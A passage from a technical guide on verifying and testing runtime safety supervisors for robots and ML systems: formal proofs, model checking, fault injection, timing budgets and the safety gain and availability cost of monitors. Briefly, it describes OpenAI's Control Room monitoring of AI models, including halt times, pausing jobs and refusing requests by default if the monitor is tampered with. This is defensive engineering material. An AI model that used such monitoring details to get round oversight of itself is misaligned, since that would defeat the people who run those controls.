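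CopilotVerifier also checked the monitors that flew on NASA Langley's drones. These monitors warned before a dangerous change of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying them, the team submitted the proof and the results of randomised tests, which provided evidence that the monitors would not crash.

### What the proof still takes on trust

CopilotVerifier's proof ends at the bitcode. If Clang mistranslates the C code into bitcode, or the bitcode into machine code, the supervisor may be faulty even though the proof succeeded. Scott and colleagues consider this unlikely because Clang is well tested and Copilot uses only a well-understood part of C. Compiling with CompCert would remove the dependence on Clang. When Copilot's developers first tried CompCert, it did not support many of the processors their users needed. It now supports more, and the team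 plans to try again.

The verifier also works only on code that Clang has not optimised. It requires an array for each stream, but Clang may replace a one-item array with a simple variable when it optimises the code. Users can still optimise the version they install, but they then rely on Clang to preserve its behaviour. The factory robot's supervisor does little calculation, so the factory could probably install the unoptimised version.

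Floating-point numbers, which computers use to approximate real numbers, are difficult for SMT solvers. By default, CopilotVerifier therefore leaves floating-point operations such as square root uninterpreted, meaning that it checks only that both programs apply the same operations to the same values in the same order. This can cause it to reject correct translations, but not to accept wrong ones. In one example, the Copilot program divides 150 by 255 while it runs, but Clang performs the division in advance and stores the result. The verifier cannot establish that the division and the stored number are equal, so the programmer has to rewrite the calculation. An optional mode interprets basic arithmetic, but not functions such as sine.

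The proof also doesn't cover the application's trigger functions. CopilotVerifier replaces each one with a stand-in that records when the monitor calls it and with what arguments. In the factory, the proof would show that the supervisor calls the robot's stop function at the right times. It would succeed even if that function did nothing, so the function needs tests with the real brake.

Scott and colleagues also trust Crucible's model of bitcode and the library that translates Copilot programs into formulas. They have no robust way to test that library beyond careful engineering and comparing it by hand with Copilot's interpreter. If the library translated an operation incorrectly, the verifier would compare the C code with the wrong behaviour.

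Auditors may find the proof hard to assess, since it consists mostly of long solver queries. The verifier can print each query with a plain description of what it establishes, but the team is still working out how to make this evidence acceptable to auditors.

### Theorems about a monitor written in Lean

Rashid uses a proof assistant for LeanSafeHRC, a four-stage monitor. After determining the risk level, the monitor chooses one of four actions, listed here in increasing severity: continue, slow down, protective stop or emergency stop. Its policy allows all four when the situation is safe, all but continuing at the warning level, either kind of stop at the danger level, and only the emergency stop in an emergency.

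Rashid proves three main theorems, which hold for every configuration and every set of observations:

- **Policy soundness:** the policy allows the chosen action at the current risk level.
- **Safe continuation:** the robot continues without restriction only if the risk level is safe.
- **Minimal intervention:** the policy allows no action milder than the chosen one.

Minimal intervention matters because a monitor that always ordered an emergency stop would satisfy the other two theorems, since the policy allows that action at every level and the robot would never continue. Minimal intervention rules this monitor out because the policy also allows the robot to continue when the situation is safe. The theorem takes the policy as given, so the policy itself could still be stricter than necessary.

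All three theorems take as given the risk level that the monitor has calculated. They would still hold if a programming mistake made the first stage classify every situation as safe, because continuing would then always be allowed and always be the mildest action. Rashid also proves that the monitor produces the expected risk level and action in seven example situations, and these proofs would expose that mistake. They could miss an error that affects only certain combinations of distance and speed. To rule out such an error, an engineer could prove directly that the monitor orders a stop whenever the measured distance is below the stopping distance.

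Even that theorem would concern only the measured distance. Rashid's proofs do not cover how the monitor obtains its observations or how its thresholds are chosen. If the scanner misses somebody, the monitor may let the robot continue even though every theorem holds.

The factory robot's latch would need a different kind of theorem, because it depends on earlier inputs. An engineer could prove in Lean that after any C, every command is "stop" until an R arrives, however long that takes. The proof would go one input at a time, much like CopilotVerifier's. Lean checks that the proof is valid, but someone still has to compare the final theorem statement with the written requirement, because the engineer may have stated the wrong theorem. *CompCert4Lean* warns of the same risk when agents translate theorems from one proof assistant to another.

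### A model-checked agent

A model checker can also explore everything a small program might do. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used one on a supervisor for a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. The requirement was that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The supervisor is an agent with a single rule: if it receives the signal "too close", it sends a stop command and records that the robot has stopped.

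The model checker confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. This is weaker than the requirement in two ways. First, it sets no deadline, because the model checker does not support explicit timing. At half a metre per second, the robot covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so a slow response could satisfy the property and still end in a collision. Second, the property covers only the agent's beliefs. The agent records that it has stopped immediately after sending the command, whether or not the robot has actually stopped.

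Another component passes movement commands to the motors and replaces them with zero-speed commands when the agent requests a stop. The component is written in Python, but Benjumea and colleagues proved its logic in a separate model written in Dafny, a verification language. The proof applies to the Python code only if the code matches the model. The two may differ on one point. The paper describes the component as resuming normal commands once stop requests cease, but in the model only an explicit "false" message clears the stop. Translation validation is meant to detect such mismatches.

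The model checker also received simplified signals instead of laser readings, so the proof does not cover the conversion from readings to "too close". Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot stops near a hazard.

### Automatic proofs about rules

If a supervisor consists only of logical rules with fixed thresholds, a program can sometimes decide any question about it without human help. *A Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic* describes a method that works because a rule that compares a number only with fixed thresholds gives the same result for all values in the same interval. For example, if the factory robot's rules have thresholds at 1.225 m and at 3 m, where the near zone ends, there are three intervals: distances up to 1.225 m, those between 1.225 m and 3 m, and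 those beyond 3 m. Checking one distance from each interval is enough to prove a property of any single reading. Conformance tests also use one value per class, but they rely on the code having the right classes, whereas this method derives the intervals from the rules themselves.

The researchers tried the method on two supervisors. One compares a certified version of a car's lane-change software with an updated version, and excludes any action that the certified version classifies as unsafe. The other is the engine's control unit, which calculates ignition and fuel-injection timing. The tool settled 16 questions about them, such as whether a calculated value always stays within its safety limits. Each question took between 0.2 and 22.6 seconds.

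Eight of the 16 properties were false. Two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, proved most of the true ones but failed to settle any of the false ones within 40 minutes. This is a serious weakness for finding faults, because a faulty supervisor makes a desired property false. When the solver runs out of time, an engineer can't tell whether the supervisor is wrong or the proof is just difficult.

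The method's speed comes from strict limits on what the rules can contain. Once the known facts have been filled in, a rule can compare a value only with a fixed number, so a rule that calculates a braking distance from the square of the speed would not qualify. Some questions also become very large. For one about the engine, the tool needed 1,609 test values and expanded a 26-kilobyte description to about 20 megabytes. The tool does not yet produce evidence that its own translation is correct. The engine proofs cover a set of rules that represents part of the control program and leaves out the final adjustment for engine knock.

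### Cross-checking against a second engine

When no proof is available, engineers can run the same inputs through two independently built monitors and investigate every difference. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a monitor that supervises AI agents planning medical evacuations. Some of the monitor's rules concern the order and timing of events, such as the rule that a flight for an urgent casualty must leave within an hour of the report.

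The researchers recorded 18 test scenarios with 32 points in time, and their own monitor found violations at six of these points. MonPoly, an established monitoring engine, found exactly the same six. A second engine, DejaVu, found only five. Its basic language can express the order of events but not time limits, so the researchers gave it versions of the rules without them. DejaVu missed a flight that had all the necessary clearances but left too late, which did not violate the rule it was checking. Similarly, a second engine for the factory robot would accept a stop that came two seconds late if its rule required only that the robot stop after someone comes close.

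A disagreement may therefore come from the engines, the properties given to them or the data passed between them. Before the final comparison, Kekatos and colleagues also found and corrected a mistake in how their own software exported events to the other engines.

How much the engines' agreement shows depends on the inputs. Two of the six formulas that MonPoly checked were meant to detect flights without clearance or launch authority, but every flight in the scenarios had both. The engines each reported no violation, which is no evidence that either would detect one.

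*FCP* (2026) describes a much larger comparison, for a compiler that turns monitoring rules into hardware designs. Random inputs exposed three defects in the compiler. After its developers fixed them, the compiled monitors agreed with a reference version in all 1,747,852 cycles compared. The developers then used mutation testing to measure the comparison's sensitivity. It detected 1,436 of 1,840 alterations, or 78%, but only 14 of 120 for text readings. Some of the undetected alterations may have been harmless. Even so, a comparison can produce a very large number of matching results while checking one type of input poorly.

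This comparison also complements a proof. The *FCP* developers had proved in Lean that a transcription of the compiled monitors was correct, and the random inputs tested whether the actual designs behaved the same way. Sending the same random messages to the Python component and its Dafny model could similarly address the gap in Safe-ROS.

Comparing two engines won't reveal a mistake they share. Earlier versions of Copilot generated C code in two ways and used a model checker to confirm that the results were equivalent. Scott and colleagues point out that this could catch many errors but did not prove that either version matched the original program. To make shared mistakes less likely for the factory robot, a second programmer should write the comparison version from the written requirement, without looking at the first programmer's code. Randomly generated inputs are also better than ordinary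 logs for comparing the two versions, because a log from a day when nobody came close to the robot doesn't test the latch.

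## Testing the supervisor within the whole system

A proof or complete test suite for the supervisor covers only what happens between receiving a reading and issuing a command. Outside the supervisor, the scanner may send old or wrong readings, a busy processor or network may delay the stop command, and the brake may not respond to it.

The brake may also work as commanded when stopping is the wrong response. Suppose the robot has pressed somebody's hand against a workbench. The supervisor stops the robot and latches, and the hand stays trapped. Reset works only when everyone is far away, but the trapped person can't leave. The code does what the rule table specifies, so no test against the table would reveal the problem. Testers have to try the stop in awkward positions and check that a person can be freed, for example by releasing the brake by hand.

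### A timing budget

The factory robot must begin braking within 0.15 seconds of a person crossing the stopping threshold. Several parts share that time, so engineers give each one an allowance and then measure it with the whole system under load. With illustrative numbers, the result might be:

| Step | Allowed (s) | Longest measured (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the scanner's next reading | 0.05 | 0.05 |
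| Process the reading and send it | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Supervisor decides | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Stop command reaches the motor drive | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Brake begins to grip | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The supervisor's code is the same in both columns. It decides late because the planner has overloaded the processor. A busy network then delays its command, and the brake is worn.

In the extra 0.2 seconds, the person walks another 0.32 m and the robot moves another 0.20 m. The safe distance therefore grows by 0.52 m, from 1.225 m with the original reaction time to 1.745 m. If the factory leaves the threshold at 1.225 m and the person keeps walking towards the robot, they will collide 0.13 seconds after the robot starts to brake, while it is still moving at about 0.6 m/s. The robot stops too late even if the code passes every logic test, so the factory has to shorten the delays or move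 the threshold out to 1.745 m.

Engineers also need to time the whole chain at once, because timing each step separately can miss the waiting between steps. If the supervisor checks for new readings every 0.05 seconds and the scanner isn't synchronized with it, a reading may wait almost 0.05 seconds before the supervisor reads it.

The two kinds of measurement gave very different results on the inverted pendulum that Nesti and colleagues built. Each step they timed in the protected part of the system took less than 0.004 milliseconds, while the complete exchange with the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.976 milliseconds. The control period is 4 milliseconds, so the longest exchange left a margin of 0.6%, and the longest of 10,000 measurements may not be the longest possible. Their monitor therefore checks every 2 milliseconds whether a new command has arrived from the network, so that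 it can switch to the safe controller if one is late.

A stated response time also needs a starting point. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives a halt time of 35 seconds for AI models in its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* specifies that this time runs from the decision to intervene, so it excludes detection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August the company's target was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a halt had to wait for such an alert, the 35 seconds would be a small part of the total.

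凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the monitoring models can now pause some jobs directly. It also says the 35-second delay comes from a cache in the step that authorises each request to a model. A time budget that lists every step separately makes such a delay easy to find.

### From simulation to the factory floor

Testers usually begin with simulations, which are cheap and harm nobody, and replace the simulated parts with real ones as they go. For the factory robot, the stages could be:

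| Stage | What testers inject | What they record | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation: real supervisor code, simple equations for motion | Dangerous planner commands; late, missing and wrong readings | Inputs, commands and the smallest gap between robot and person | The robot stops before contact in every run |
| High-fidelity simulation: adds sensor noise, slipping and realistic braking | The same faults, with worn brakes and stray reflections | The same data, and the time of each step | The robot still stops before contact, and engineers can explain any difference from the first stage |
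| Hardware in the loop: real supervisor computer and network, simulated robot and people | Processor overload, network traffic, unplugged cables, voltage dips, clock errors | Times of the electrical signals going in and out | Every stop signal meets its share of the budget, and every fault leads to a safe output |
| Physical trials: the complete workcell, with a dummy as the person | A frozen scanner, wrong planner commands, a dummy that appears suddenly | Positions and speeds, measured by separate instruments | Braking starts within 0.15 s, the robot is stationary within 0.5 s without touching the dummy, and it stays stopped until reset |

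The early stages can cover thousands of situations and help testers choose the few to try on the real machine. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends searching simulations for regions where the system's behaviour changes rapidly and concentrating real-world tests there. For the factory robot, these regions include distances just above and below the stopping threshold, and the moment when someone steps out from behind a pillar.

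Hardware-in-the-loop testing is valuable mainly because it shows whether the supervisor responds in time. A software simulation can pause when the supervisor is slow and then continue as if no time had passed, but a real network and clock keep running. The scanner is still simulated at this stage and produces only the errors programmed into it, so errors caused by dust on the real scanner's window won't appear until the physical trials.

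Testers can't rely on the supervisor to protect them in those trials, because it is the component under test. They need a dummy, a fence and an emergency stop that works without the supervisor. When a trial produces an unexpected result, such as a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, engineers should rerun the simulations with the measured value.

### A supervisor that passed in simulation and failed on the robot

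*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports an October 2026 evaluation of a Simplex supervisor in three of these stages, all but hardware in the loop. The supervisor monitors a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. Every 0.05 seconds, it predicts where the main controller's command will take the robot. If none of the backup controllers is certain to recover the robot from there, a backup takes over. The researchers injected the same fault throughout by reversing the main controller's turning command, so that it steered the robot away from the path.

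The first stage used the same equations of motion as the safety analysis. The supervisor predicted one step ahead, and the researchers ran four sets of 1,000 simulations on random paths. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m, so every run passed.

The researchers next used Gazebo, a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels, a noisy motion sensor and position updates only once a second. With a one-step prediction, the robot now strayed by up to 3.3 m. Its real motion differs from the equations, which leave out slipping, motor delays and acceleration limits. By the time the supervisor detected a problem one step ahead, it was too late to recover. Predicting ten steps (half a second) ahead kept the deviation below one metre, so the researchers chose that setting for the physical robot.

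The physical robot drove around circles of three sizes, using either of two backup controllers or both together. The results for each prediction length were:

| Steps predicted | Idealised simulation | Gazebo, circular path | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

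Each figure is the largest deviation in any configuration. A 10-step prediction was enough to keep the real robot within the one-metre limit when it had only one backup controller. With both backup controllers, the robot exceeded the limit in three of 43 interventions, although an earlier Gazebo simulation with both, on a wavy path, had shown no violations in 28 interventions. Only the 15-step prediction passed in every physical configuration, with no violations in 70 interventions.

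The first simulation correctly showed that the switching logic worked if the robot moved as the equations predicted, but the later stages showed that the robot did not move that way. Gazebo correctly predicted that a longer horizon would help, but slightly underestimated how long it had to be. Engineers who stopped testing at that stage would have deployed a supervisor that sometimes failed.

The supervisor also changed between stages. It estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby points. The researchers took these points from a short stretch of path in the first simulation and a much longer one afterwards, because noise would otherwise have caused false alarms. The longer stretch can hide a sharp bend, so the supervisor may miss a dangerous command. Results from the first stage therefore don't automatically apply to the version on the robot, and anyone who changes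 a setting between stages should repeat the earlier tests with the new value.

The physical tests also provided timing data. Over 81,749 cycles, the supervisor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, about 150 times as long. The timing budget must allow for the worst case rather than the average, and 4.13 milliseconds fits easily into a period of 50 milliseconds. The researchers have not yet explained why the worst case took so much longer than the average.

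Finally, the robot drove an urban test track three times, controlled by a neural network that had learned from a human driver, and stayed within 0.42 m of the path. In these runs the supervisor predicted 12 steps ahead, which the tests on circles had not covered. The three successful runs are much weaker evidence for the 12-step setting than the 70 interventions are for the 15-step setting.

### Faults in the supervised system

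Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose. Testers inject faults into the supervised system to check whether the supervisor acts. The reversed steering command is one example. The factory could also replace its planner with a program that drives the robot at full speed towards the dummy.

Ordinary operation may never exercise the supervisor. Nesti and colleagues built a rover that, like the factory robot, slows down in two zones, stops in a third and waits for an operator to acknowledge the stop. The two slow zones limit its speed to 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s, but its neural network never commands more than 1 m/s. Normal driving would not have revealed it if both limits were missing from the code.

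Nesti and colleagues therefore made the system misbehave by replacing the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s and sending the rover towards a wall. The zones slowed it in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, which triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds. In a third test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's commands. The rover began to weave, but the supervisor limited its speed near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision or a safety stop.

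These tests don't cover every direction equally well. The corridor was about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops. They judged these zones sufficient for speeds up to 1 m/s, whereas the front zones had to work at 3 m/s. A faulty controller that drove the rover sideways into a wall at top speed would be a harder test than any they reported.

Testers should also confirm that the injected fault is dangerous. If the faulty planner happens to steer around the dummy, the robot will pass the test even with a broken supervisor. Reversing the delivery robot's steering, at least, was clearly a demanding test, because the robot made eleven-metre excursions with a one-step prediction.

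### Faults in the supervisor's inputs, clock and outputs

Testers also create faults that affect the supervisor itself to see whether it fails safe. The Department of Defense lists conditions to test, including invalid inputs, slow or broken networks, crashes, and shortages of memory or processing time.

Testers should both unplug the scanner and freeze its software, because the supervisor may detect one fault and miss the other. When the scanner is unplugged, readings stop arriving, which the supervisor can easily detect. When the software freezes, messages may keep arriving on time with the same old distance. The supervisor can detect this only if each reading includes a value that must change, such as a counter or the time of measurement. Testers should also try a wrong but believable reading, such as 3 m when the dummy is at 1 m. A supervisor with one scanner cannot detect this error,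 so the test may show that the cell needs a second sensor.

Testers should treat the clock similarly, because a deadline may never expire if the clock jumps backwards. They can stop the clock or shift it by a second in either direction while the dummy approaches. The robot should either respond on time or stop because the times make no sense.

A tester can check the supervisor's outputs by cutting the wire that carries the stop command, holding that wire at the value for "go", or preventing the brake from engaging. If the brake doesn't engage, the supervisor should detect that the robot is still moving and stop it another way, such as by cutting power to the motors, provided that the robot stays stable without power. If there is no other way to stop the robot, a single fault leaves people unprotected.

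The Department of Defense warns that fault injection tests can miss failures that don't appear immediately. After each injected fault, testers should therefore move the dummy across the threshold and check that the robot stops. They should also repeat the fault at different moments, because a crash just before the supervisor sends a stop command is more dangerous than one just after.

### Valid commands at the wrong time

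A valid command can be dangerous if it arrives at the wrong time. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues studied this problem on Dala, an experimental planetary rover at LAAS-CNRS. The rover's lowest software layer controls its hardware and can receive requests from the layers above at any time. To protect the rover, this layer must reject an untimely request or interrupt an activity that conflicts with the request.

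The researchers defined 21 safety properties. Some require a module to be initialised before it does anything else, or one activity to finish before another begins. Others forbid two activities to run at once. The researchers then wrote a valid script for a typical mission, in which the rover drives to given places, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. From this they made 300 altered scripts by randomly deleting a request, inserting an extra one or swapping two. They altered the commands, whereas mutation testing of the supervisor alters its code.

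Seven scripts were so obviously faulty that the layer above refused to run them. The other 293 ran on three versions of the protection software, which took about 25 hours. The rover was simulated, because such commands could have made a real one behave dangerously. A separate program then read the logs and decided whether each request should have been blocked and whether it was:

| Version | Runs that hung | Runs with a missed intervention | Runs with a needless intervention | Runs without any of these |
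|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenoM, the established version | 0 | 74 | 5 | 74.1% |
| BIP-A, an early version built from a formal model | 42 | 40 | 0 | 72.7% |
| BIP-B, a corrected version of BIP-A | 1 | 11 | 0 | 95.9% |

The percentages come from tests with randomly altered scripts, so they don't predict how often a rover would fail on a real mission. The comparison between the three versions is still fair because all three ran the same scripts.

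The faults are more informative than the numbers. BIP-A was supposed to enforce the order of activities but never did, because the model omitted the relevant part. The single run that hung BIP-B exposed a defect in the code generator. Powell and colleagues had a formally proven model, but the program running on the rover was not a faithful translation of it.

An overall score can hide a missing protection. GenoM intervened correctly in 93.1% of the cases that required it, although it had no protection for two of the four families of properties, because most of the dangerous requests concerned the other two. Testers should therefore report results for each hazard separately.

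Some of the verdicts were also wrong. The researchers examined by hand the 11 BIP-B runs in which interventions were reported as missed, and concluded that the software had behaved correctly every time. A request takes a moment to travel from the interface, where the log records it, to the software that acts on it. Two events that happen almost together can therefore appear in the log in the wrong order. The same effect could make a real failure look correct, and nobody would investigate it. Powell and colleagues suggest marking verdicts on nearly simultaneous events as suspicious and, for extremely critical systems, observing the software more closely.

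GenoM's needless interventions had another cause. Its initialisation requests interrupted every other activity. The documentation didn't mention this, so the checking program counted the interruptions as errors. Because the program worked from stored logs, the researchers could correct a rule and recheck all the runs in half an hour instead of repeating 25 hours of tests.

### Tests that continue in service

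A supervisor that passed every trial can fail a month later, and the failure will stay hidden as long as nobody comes close to the robot. The factory can look for such dormant failures with a self-test. Each morning, before the robot moves, the test could give the supervisor an artificial reading of 0.8 m and check that it commands a stop and latches. This takes a fraction of a second, but it tests neither the scanner nor the brake. The robot must be stationary during the test because the artificial reading replaces the real one.

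Tripping the supervisor at regular intervals tests the whole chain. Someone moves a dummy across the threshold while the robot is running, and instruments measure how long the robot takes to stop. If the stopping time rises from 0.42 seconds to 0.45 and then 0.48 over several months, the factory can replace the brake before the stopping time exceeds the 0.5-second limit.

How often to do this depends on how long the factory is willing to leave a fault undiscovered. If a hidden fault occurs on average once every *M* years and a test every *T* years always finds it, the supervisor is out of action for a fraction of the time of about

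*T* / (2*M*)

as long as *T* is much shorter than *M*. The factor of two is there because a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests. With one fault every ten years, a yearly test leaves the robot unprotected about 5% of the time, and a monthly test about 0.4%. The formula applies only to faults that the test can detect. A daily self-test of the software does nothing to shorten the time that a worn brake goes unnoticed.

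Some failures are too dangerous to leave until the next test. If the supervisor crashes, the robot should stop and an alarm should sound. The supervisor's "go" and "slow" messages can serve as a heartbeat, like the one on the remotely driven wheelchair, so that the motor drive stops the robot when the messages stop. Similarly, 凤凰网 reports that requests to the models covered by OpenAI's Control Room are refused by default if Control Room fails, is switched off or is tampered with. The supervisor's messages must come from the same loop that makes its decisions, because a separate timer could keep sending them after the decisions have stopped.

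The drive also needs a limit on how long it waits between messages before braking, and that limit affects the timing budget. Suppose a person crosses the threshold just after a reading, and the supervisor sends one last "go" and crashes. With the allowances above, that message reaches the drive 0.06 seconds after the reading. The drive then waits until the limit expires, and the brake takes another 0.04 seconds to grip. To begin braking within 0.15 seconds, the drive can wait only 0.05 seconds. That is also the interval between messages, so a single late message would stop the robot. If the factory wants to tolerate one lost message, it must allow 0.20 seconds before braking and move the stopping threshold out by another 0.13 m.

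## Measuring the hazard removed and the availability lost

Trials with a dummy show whether the factory robot stops in time, but not how much harm the supervisor prevents in a year of work or how much work the factory loses to needless stops. The factory needs both figures, because a supervisor that never let the robot move would be useless even though it would prevent every collision.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for this. The paper develops them for monitors that check a learned perception model, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, but the definitions suit other supervisors too.

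### Three measures

After the model gives an output for some input, the system goes on operating, and every later moment gets a safety score and a mission score. A collision lowers the safety score, and a standstill lowers the mission score. The safety return *S* is the sum of the safety scores that follow an output, and the mission return *M* is the sum of the mission scores. Guerin and colleagues compare the system without the monitor, the same system with the monitor, and an ideal system whose model is always right. They average the differences over the whole operating domain and give likelier inputs more weight:

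- Safety Gain = average of [*S*(with) − *S*(without)]
- Residual Hazard = average of [*S*(perfect) − *S*(with)]
- Availability Cost = average of [*M*(without) − *M*(with)]

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is what remains, and Availability Cost is the work that the system loses. When the first two are added together, *S*(with) cancels out:

Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = average of [*S*(perfect) − *S*(without)]

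The right-hand side is the hazard of the unsupervised system, which is the same for every monitor. Any hazard that a monitor fails to remove therefore counts toward its Residual Hazard. This total covers only harm that a perfect model would have avoided. If a worn brake would injure someone no matter how good the model was, that injury appears in neither measure.

Nobody can list every situation in an operating domain, so engineers estimate the averages from a sample of inputs with known correct answers. They also replace the returns with simpler scores. The simplest scheme gives a safety score of 0 when the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and 1 otherwise. The mission score is 0 when the model is right and the monitor rejects its output, and 1 otherwise.

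Suppose a model processes 1,000 inputs and gets 200 of them wrong. The monitor rejects 100 of the wrong outputs and 240 of the correct ones:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Model right | 560 | 240 | 800 |

The average safety score is 0.80 without the monitor, 0.90 with it and 1 with a perfect model. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard are therefore both 0.10, and they add up to the original hazard of 0.20. The average mission score falls from 1 to 0.76, so the Availability Cost is 0.24. The system stops for 34% of inputs, which is higher than the Availability Cost because justified rejections don't lower the mission score.

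A gain of 0.10 means that the monitor caught half of the errors, but a monitor that rejected 340 outputs at random would catch about 68 errors, for a gain of 0.068. Most of this monitor's gain therefore comes from rejecting many outputs, and only the remaining 0.032 comes from telling good outputs from bad ones. Among the outputs it accepts, 15% are still wrong, compared with 20% of all outputs. This calculation is worth doing for any Safety Gain, and it needs only the three published figures.

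### The result depends on what counts as harm

The simple scheme treats all errors as equally harmful. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than confusing two similar speed limits. Suppose that 10 of the 200 errors above involve stop signs, that each is 20 times as harmful as an ordinary error, and that the monitor misses all 10. The total hazard is 190 + 200 = 390 units, of which the monitor removes 100. With the same rejections as before, it removes about a quarter of the hazard instead of half.

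Guerin and colleagues scored monitors in two ways for each of three applications. The first application was an image classifier, tested with photographs whose brightness they had altered. One scheme rewarded a monitor for rejecting images that the classifier got wrong, and the other for rejecting altered images, whether or not the classifier got them right. A monitor that learned its features separately from the classifier recognised altered images much better than one built on the classifier's own features. But when scored on the classifier's errors, its Availability Cost was 0.304, about twice that of the other monitor.

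Their second application was a simulated car with an emergency brake. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers spoiled the camera images with smoke, glare, noise and other faults. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. When the researchers counted errors of the pedestrian detector frame by frame, the monitor looked excellent. When they counted collisions and the time the car spent moving, it looked poor:

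| What the score counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The Availability Cost rose so much because a false alarm ended the run. Each run had 220 frames, so a false alarm at frame 44 could waste the remaining 176 frames, or 80% of the run, although it counts as only one wrong frame in the first scheme. The safety figures rest on only about eight collisions, based on an unsupervised hazard of 0.15 over 53 runs, and the monitor prevented about four of them. The simulated car also stopped instantly when it braked, which a real car cannot do.

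The factory robot has the same problem because its stop is latched. If a stray reflection stops the robot and an operator takes two minutes to reset it, one false reading halts work for as long as 2,400 readings take. A false-alarm rate per reading would make this loss look negligible.

In the third application, a drone had to make an emergency landing in a city, and the monitor could reject landing zones proposed by the drone's perception model. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on whether it rejected unsafe zones, but about a third when scored on the safety of the place where the drone would come down. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone opens a parachute where it is, which may be over a road. Rejecting a good zone can therefore be dangerous, and for some images the Safety Gain was negative.

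All of these monitors looked better, on at least one measure, when researchers scored them in isolation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), cites another comparison with a similar outcome, in which simulation revealed several safety violations that offline tests had missed. Scores for the whole system are closer to the harm that people care about, but they depend on the simulation and on assumptions such as instant braking. An engineer who reports a Safety Gain should also state the scoring rule and explain why it fits the hazard analysis.

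### Supervisors that contain a learned model

Engineers can test the factory's supervisor completely because they have a finite reference model of it. They would have no such model for camera images if the factory added a camera and a neural network to recognise someone kneeling below the scanner's beam. Nobody can write down the condition that separates all images with a person from all those without one, which is why the factory would need a neural network. A proof could still show that the code runs the network correctly, but not that the network recognises people.

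Engineers therefore have to measure how well a learned monitor works on data. Such a monitor usually produces a score, and an engineer uses data to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, adapted two versions of a monitor that looks for unusual camera images, and set the thresholds so that about 5% of a sample of normal images would trigger an alarm. Neither version kept that false-alarm rate on their test set for a self-driving car. One raised alarms for 16 of 91 safe plans, or 18%, and caught three of nine unsafe ones. The other raised alarms for only 3% of the safe plans but caught none of the unsafe ones.

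Conditions can also change after the tests. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change:

- Fog, poor light or a failing sensor alters the image but not the scene.
- Familiar objects look different, as when a network trained in summer meets pedestrians in winter coats.
- Something appears for which the network has no category, such as a dog on the road.
- An attacker alters the scene deliberately, for example by painting lines on the road that the network takes for lane markings.

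In the factory, new lamps or a new uniform might increase both the camera's false alarms and its missed demands, but would not affect the distance threshold. Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures are valid only for one model in one operating domain. A monitor that learned what is normal from the planner's own neural network therefore needs a new evaluation for each new network, which removes part of the economic case for a supervisor.

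### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

The most complete example of such an evaluation is *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an April 2026 study of a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. An aircraft could calculate its position from where the runway appears in the image, so a misplaced outline could make that position wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others.

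The network draws a box around the runway. The standard for a correct box is strict, because the area it shares with the true box must be at least 70% of the area that the two cover together. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws any wrong box. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images, so the hazard without monitors was 0.202.

Dario and colleagues then added three monitors, each aimed at a different source of errors:

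- The position monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operating domain, for example no more than three nautical miles from the runway and rolling by no more than 10 degrees. It uses other sensors and never examines the image. Researchers call this operational design domain (ODD) monitoring.
- The image monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied its pixels are) and quantity of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. This is out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring.
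- The internal monitor examines values in the network's last layer before the output. It rejects a detection if these values fall outside the ranges that correct detections produced during training. This is out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitoring.

The first three columns of figures below come from the study. The last is the gain that the same number of rejections would achieve at random, calculated as in the example of 1,000 inputs:

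| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Gain at random |
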